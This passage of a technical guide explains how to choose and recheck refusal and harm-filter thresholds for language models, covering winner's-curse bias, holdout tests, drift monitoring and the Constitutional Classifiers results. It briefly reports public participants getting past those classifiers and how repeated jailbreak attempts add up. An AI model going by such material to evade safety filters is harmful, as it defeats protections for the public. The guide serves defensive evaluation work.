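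The effect is smaller when the settings' true scores differ. If the developer in the shared example evaluates S once at each setting from 0.2 to 0.9 and picks the highest score, that score averages 76.5. The best true score is 73.5, and the true score of the chosen setting averages 71.7. On average, the reported score is therefore 3.0 points above the best true score and 4.8 points above the chosen setting's true score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that researchers have used the term "winner's curse" for different gaps of this kind. Users lose an average of 1.8 points because the developer doesn't always choose the best setting, and correcting the reported score doesn't reduce this loss unless the correction changes which setting is chosen.

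The same thing happens with a limit on the harm rate. When t = 0.5 passes the 5% limit by luck, its measured harm rate averages 4.4%, but its true rate is 7%.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove how large the winner's bias can get. For M independent scores, it is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of their summed variances, whatever the distribution of the errors. For eight such scores, each with a standard error of 5 points, the bound is 9.4 points.

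They also measured the effect by repeatedly choosing the best of eight configurations of a small language model, using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the best true accuracy when every configuration answered all 64 questions, and 18.9 points above it when each answered a separate set of eight. This comparison suits a developer who has few questions. Sharing questions has a smaller advantage for a developer who is limited by the number of replies, because the shared design scored eight times as many answers. The extra answers alone would reduce the error by a factor of about 2.8, so sharing probably accounts for only about a factor of two.

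### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen setting again on fresh prompts and report only the new result, which isn't inflated by the luck that helped the setting win the search. This works only if the developer uses those prompts once. If the first setting fails and the developer tries others on the same prompts until one passes, the selection problem returns.

If there is no budget for another test, the developer can shrink the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the formula for candidates whose true scores vary randomly around a common average:

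expected true score = average + q × (measured score − average)

where q is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the settings are all equally good, q is zero and the best estimate is the average.

When scores rise and fall with the setting, the developer should shrink each score towards a fitted curve rather than a common average. Suppose t = 0.5 has the highest score, 82, with a standard error of 5.7, and a fitted parabola gives 72 there. If true scores typically lie about 3 points from the parabola, the developer keeps 3²/(3² + 5.7²) = 22% of the 10-point gap, which gives an estimate of 74. That typical distance of 3 points is hard to estimate from eight scores, so in practice it is partly a guess.

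Shrinking towards the wrong curve can do harm. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model predicts a large benefit at the recommended setting, but the true benefit there is zero. The model is accurate on the original data, and splitting the data into separate parts doesn't reveal the problem. A fresh test at the recommended setting would reveal it, because the test doesn't use the model.

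### How much to hold back

The table shows three ways to divide the 1,600 replies to harmful prompts in the shared example. In each case, the developer fits a logistic curve to evaluations of 200 prompts each and uses the remaining replies for a final test. The figures are rough calculations.

| Search evaluations | Prompts in final test | Search picks 0.5 or lower | Search picks 0.6 | Search picks 0.7 or higher | Final test catches a true rate of 7% |
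|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | under 1% | 66% | 34% | – |
| 6 | 400 | 1% | 69% | 30% | 93% |
| 4 | 800 | 3% | 60% | 37% | 99% |

Cutting the search from eight evaluations to six hardly affects which setting is chosen, because the two outermost settings add little information about the crossing. It is therefore sensible to use six evaluations for the search and two for the final test.

The final test is mainly useful for catching a logistic curve that fits badly, since it rarely improves the choice when the curve fits well. In the earlier example, a bad fit led the developer to choose 0.7, where the true rate was 7%. A final test on 400 prompts would expose that mistake 93% of the time.

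The developer should decide beforehand what to do if the setting fails. If harm only falls as t rises, moving up one setting is reasonable even without another test. However, the correct setting, 0.6, fails a 400-prompt test 27% of the time, and moving to 0.7 in those cases adds seven points of over-refusal. A developer who needs a formal guarantee must also use a stricter pass mark.

### Why the curve moves

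Even a perfectly chosen setting can stop being right. For example, a new model version may score the same requests differently, so an old threshold can block more or fewer of them.

*RISA* studied this problem for a system that corrects a model's refusals. Fixed rules handle clear cases, and for other requests a small classifier computes a refusal score from the model's internal state. If the model answers a request that scores above a threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. A second, lower threshold determines when the system asks the model to reconsider a refusal. The researchers set both thresholds separately for each of three models, using 175 labelled prompts and a target error rate of 5%. The refusal thresholds were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.70.

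They then varied the refusal threshold from 0.70 to 0.95. Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless ones that look risky.

| Model | Do-Not-Answer refused (%), 0.70 → 0.95 | HarmBench refused (%), 0.70 → 0.95 | OR-Bench refused (%), 0.70 → 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83 → 73 | 90 → 84 | 26 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93 → 76 | 99 → 96 | 8 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93 → 81 | 96 → 96 | 54 → 53 |

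The sweep is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that one hand-picked threshold can't replace calibration for each model, though the advice is sensible. With the first threshold at 0.70 for all three models, refusal rates on harmful requests were within three points of those with each model's own thresholds. The second threshold mattered more. The sweep kept it at 0.15, and Qwen3-4B refused 54% of OR-Bench, compared with 46% at its calibrated value of 0.57. This shows that a badly chosen value can make over-refusal worse, but not that every model needs a different value, since Llama's calibrated value was also 0.57.

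The sweep is better evidence that the type of request matters. For Llama, the same change in threshold lowered the refusal rate by 17 points on Do-Not-Answer and by three on HarmBench. Calibration doesn't carry over between sets of harmless prompts either. Llama's calibrated threshold wrongly triggered refusals for 10 of the 192 OR-Bench prompts it had initially answered (5%), but for 12 of the 98 it had initially answered from another test, XSTest (12%). If the true rate on XSTest were 5%, a result that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

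A change in users can shift the response curve even if the model stays the same. Suppose that at t = 0.6 the model refuses 5% of everyday requests and 45% of chemistry questions, and that chemistry makes up a fifth of harmless requests. The over-refusal rate is then 13%. If chemistry's share doubles, the rate rises to 21%. A developer who has recorded the refusal rate for each group can calculate the new overall rate without running another evaluation.

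Attackers look for requests that get past the current threshold, so the harm rate in use can rise even though it stays the same on the old test prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with weapons, and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic reported that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a single method that worked on every level.

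A low average rate also offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 4.5% chance of success, someone who tries twenty times has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. At t = 0.7, this chance falls only to 46%.

### When to retune

The developer should recheck the chosen setting whenever the model, the filter or the judge changes, when a new group of users arrives, or when someone reports a new kind of attack. A check takes much less work than a new search, because the developer only has to test whether the rate at one setting has changed.

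Suppose the harm rate at t = 0.6 was 4.5%, and the developer raises an alarm if at least 15 of 200 fresh prompts produce harmful replies. The chance of a false alarm is 4%. If the true rate has doubled to 9%, one evaluation detects the rise 80% of the time. If the rate has risen only to 7%, the chance of detecting it is 43%. Using two evaluations, with an alarm at 26 harmful replies out of 400, increases that chance to 68%. For over-refusal, an alarm at 35 refusals out of 200 harmless prompts detects a rise from 13% to 21% about 90% of the time.

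These figures apply only if the developer has a good estimate of the old rate. If that estimate comes from a small test, running the old and new models on the same prompts gives a fairer comparison. To test resistance to attacks, the prompts have to include recent attempts by people who know the current system.

False alarms add up when the developer repeats the check. If each check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, twelve monthly checks produce at least one in more than a third of years. The e-values described earlier avoid this buildup when the developer is watching for a breach of the limit.

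After a real alarm, one new evaluation and the old curve give a rough estimate of the new crossing, provided the curve has shifted without changing steepness. In the shared example, the log-odds of a harmful reply fall by about 4.5 per unit of t. Suppose the new measurement at 0.6 is 9%. Reducing the rate to 5% means lowering the log-odds by 0.63, which requires raising t by 0.14. The new crossing is therefore near 0.74, with a standard error of about 0.05, and the developer should test 0.8 next. If the rate at 0.8 is far from the prediction, the steepness has changed too, and the developer needs a new search.

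### Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show how hard it can be to tell a better setting from a better system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38% increase in refusals on production traffic for the first system, and Anthropic reports a 0.05% refusal rate for its successor. The first figure is an increase and the second is a rate, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the difference an 87% drop.

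The 0.38% is the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers. Sharma, Cunningham and colleagues measured it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant, but the error bars treat the two rates as separate samples. The classifiers can only add refusals, so a paired comparison on the same replies would have measured the increase much more precisely.

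The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, including any harmful queries it flagged correctly. Cunningham and colleagues obtained it from a shadow deployment, in which a system classifies real traffic without acting on the results. The model, traffic and task had all changed since the first system's figure, which was for chemical weapons only. The new system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

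Their paper also makes a closer comparison, with their own version of the earlier design. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic and the new system refused 0.05%, a drop of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

For the first system, the researchers tried combinations of two thresholds, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They chose the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits: at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations, at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, and at most 5% total false alarms on single WildChat questions. This is the constrained task from the first section, with the limit on over-refusal instead of harm. For the successor's intermediate designs, the rule was a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, which in the two-stage design applied to the second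 classifier. The successor's paper states no such rule for the final production system.

A lower refusal rate alone doesn't show that a system is better, because a developer can get one by loosening the threshold. In the shared example, each setting gives an over-refusal rate and a harmful compliance rate, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. Changing the setting from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers over-refusal from 20% to 13% and raises harmful compliance from 3% to 4.5%. No setting gives 3% harmful compliance with 10% over-refusal, so the developer needs a better model or filter to reach both.

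The first system's development is a clearer example of such an improvement. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version for the same weapons categories refused about 1.74% and also let through fewer attacks from a sample collected during testing. Loosening the prototype's thresholds could have reduced refusals, but it could not also have reduced successful attacks. The researchers had expanded the training data and the descriptions of harmless content, and had recalibrated the thresholds. However, people had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the sample probably favours the later version.

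The evidence that the final system is more robust than the earlier design is weaker than it first appears. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in 198,000 on the final system. If both were equally vulnerable per attempt, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of these 14 vulnerabilities in the final system. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the final system's overhead is 3.5% of the earlier design's.

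A fairer way to compare two curves is to fix one rate and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat and measured how many recorded attacks got past each one. A combination of two classifiers did best. The team chose its mixing weight on the same attacks used to report the result, so the reported success is probably too good, though the effect should be small because equal weights did almost as well.

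### Signs that one number is too few

Sometimes no setting is acceptable. If the developer in the shared example also wanted at most 10% over-refusal, t would have to be near 0.5, where harmful compliance is 7%. More evaluations would only confirm that the two limits are incompatible.

Different kinds of harm may also need different settings. If a test has equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, a harm rate of 4.5% at t = 0.6 could mean 1% for fraud and 8% for weapons. A setting strict enough for weapons would then needlessly refuse many harmless questions about money. In the *RISA* sweep, Llama showed a similar gap at a threshold of 0.95, refusing 96% of HarmBench but only 76% of Do-Not-Answer.

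The developer can look for such gaps in the search results. With 1,600 harmful prompts divided equally among four categories, each category's crossing has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between two crossings has a standard error of about 0.08. A gap of 0.2 between two categories chosen in advance is good evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 0.1 could easily be noise. If the developer compares all six pairs and reports the largest gap, it is likely to overstate the true difference, for the same reason that the best of eight scores is too high.

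If a gap persists on fresh prompts, the developer can set a separate threshold for each category, provided the filter can tell the categories apart. This requires no new replies if the scores are stored, but each category needs enough labelled prompts of its own. Certifying a 5% limit for each of four categories at 95% confidence per category takes at least 236 harmful prompts, 59 per category, even if the model never produces a harmful reply.
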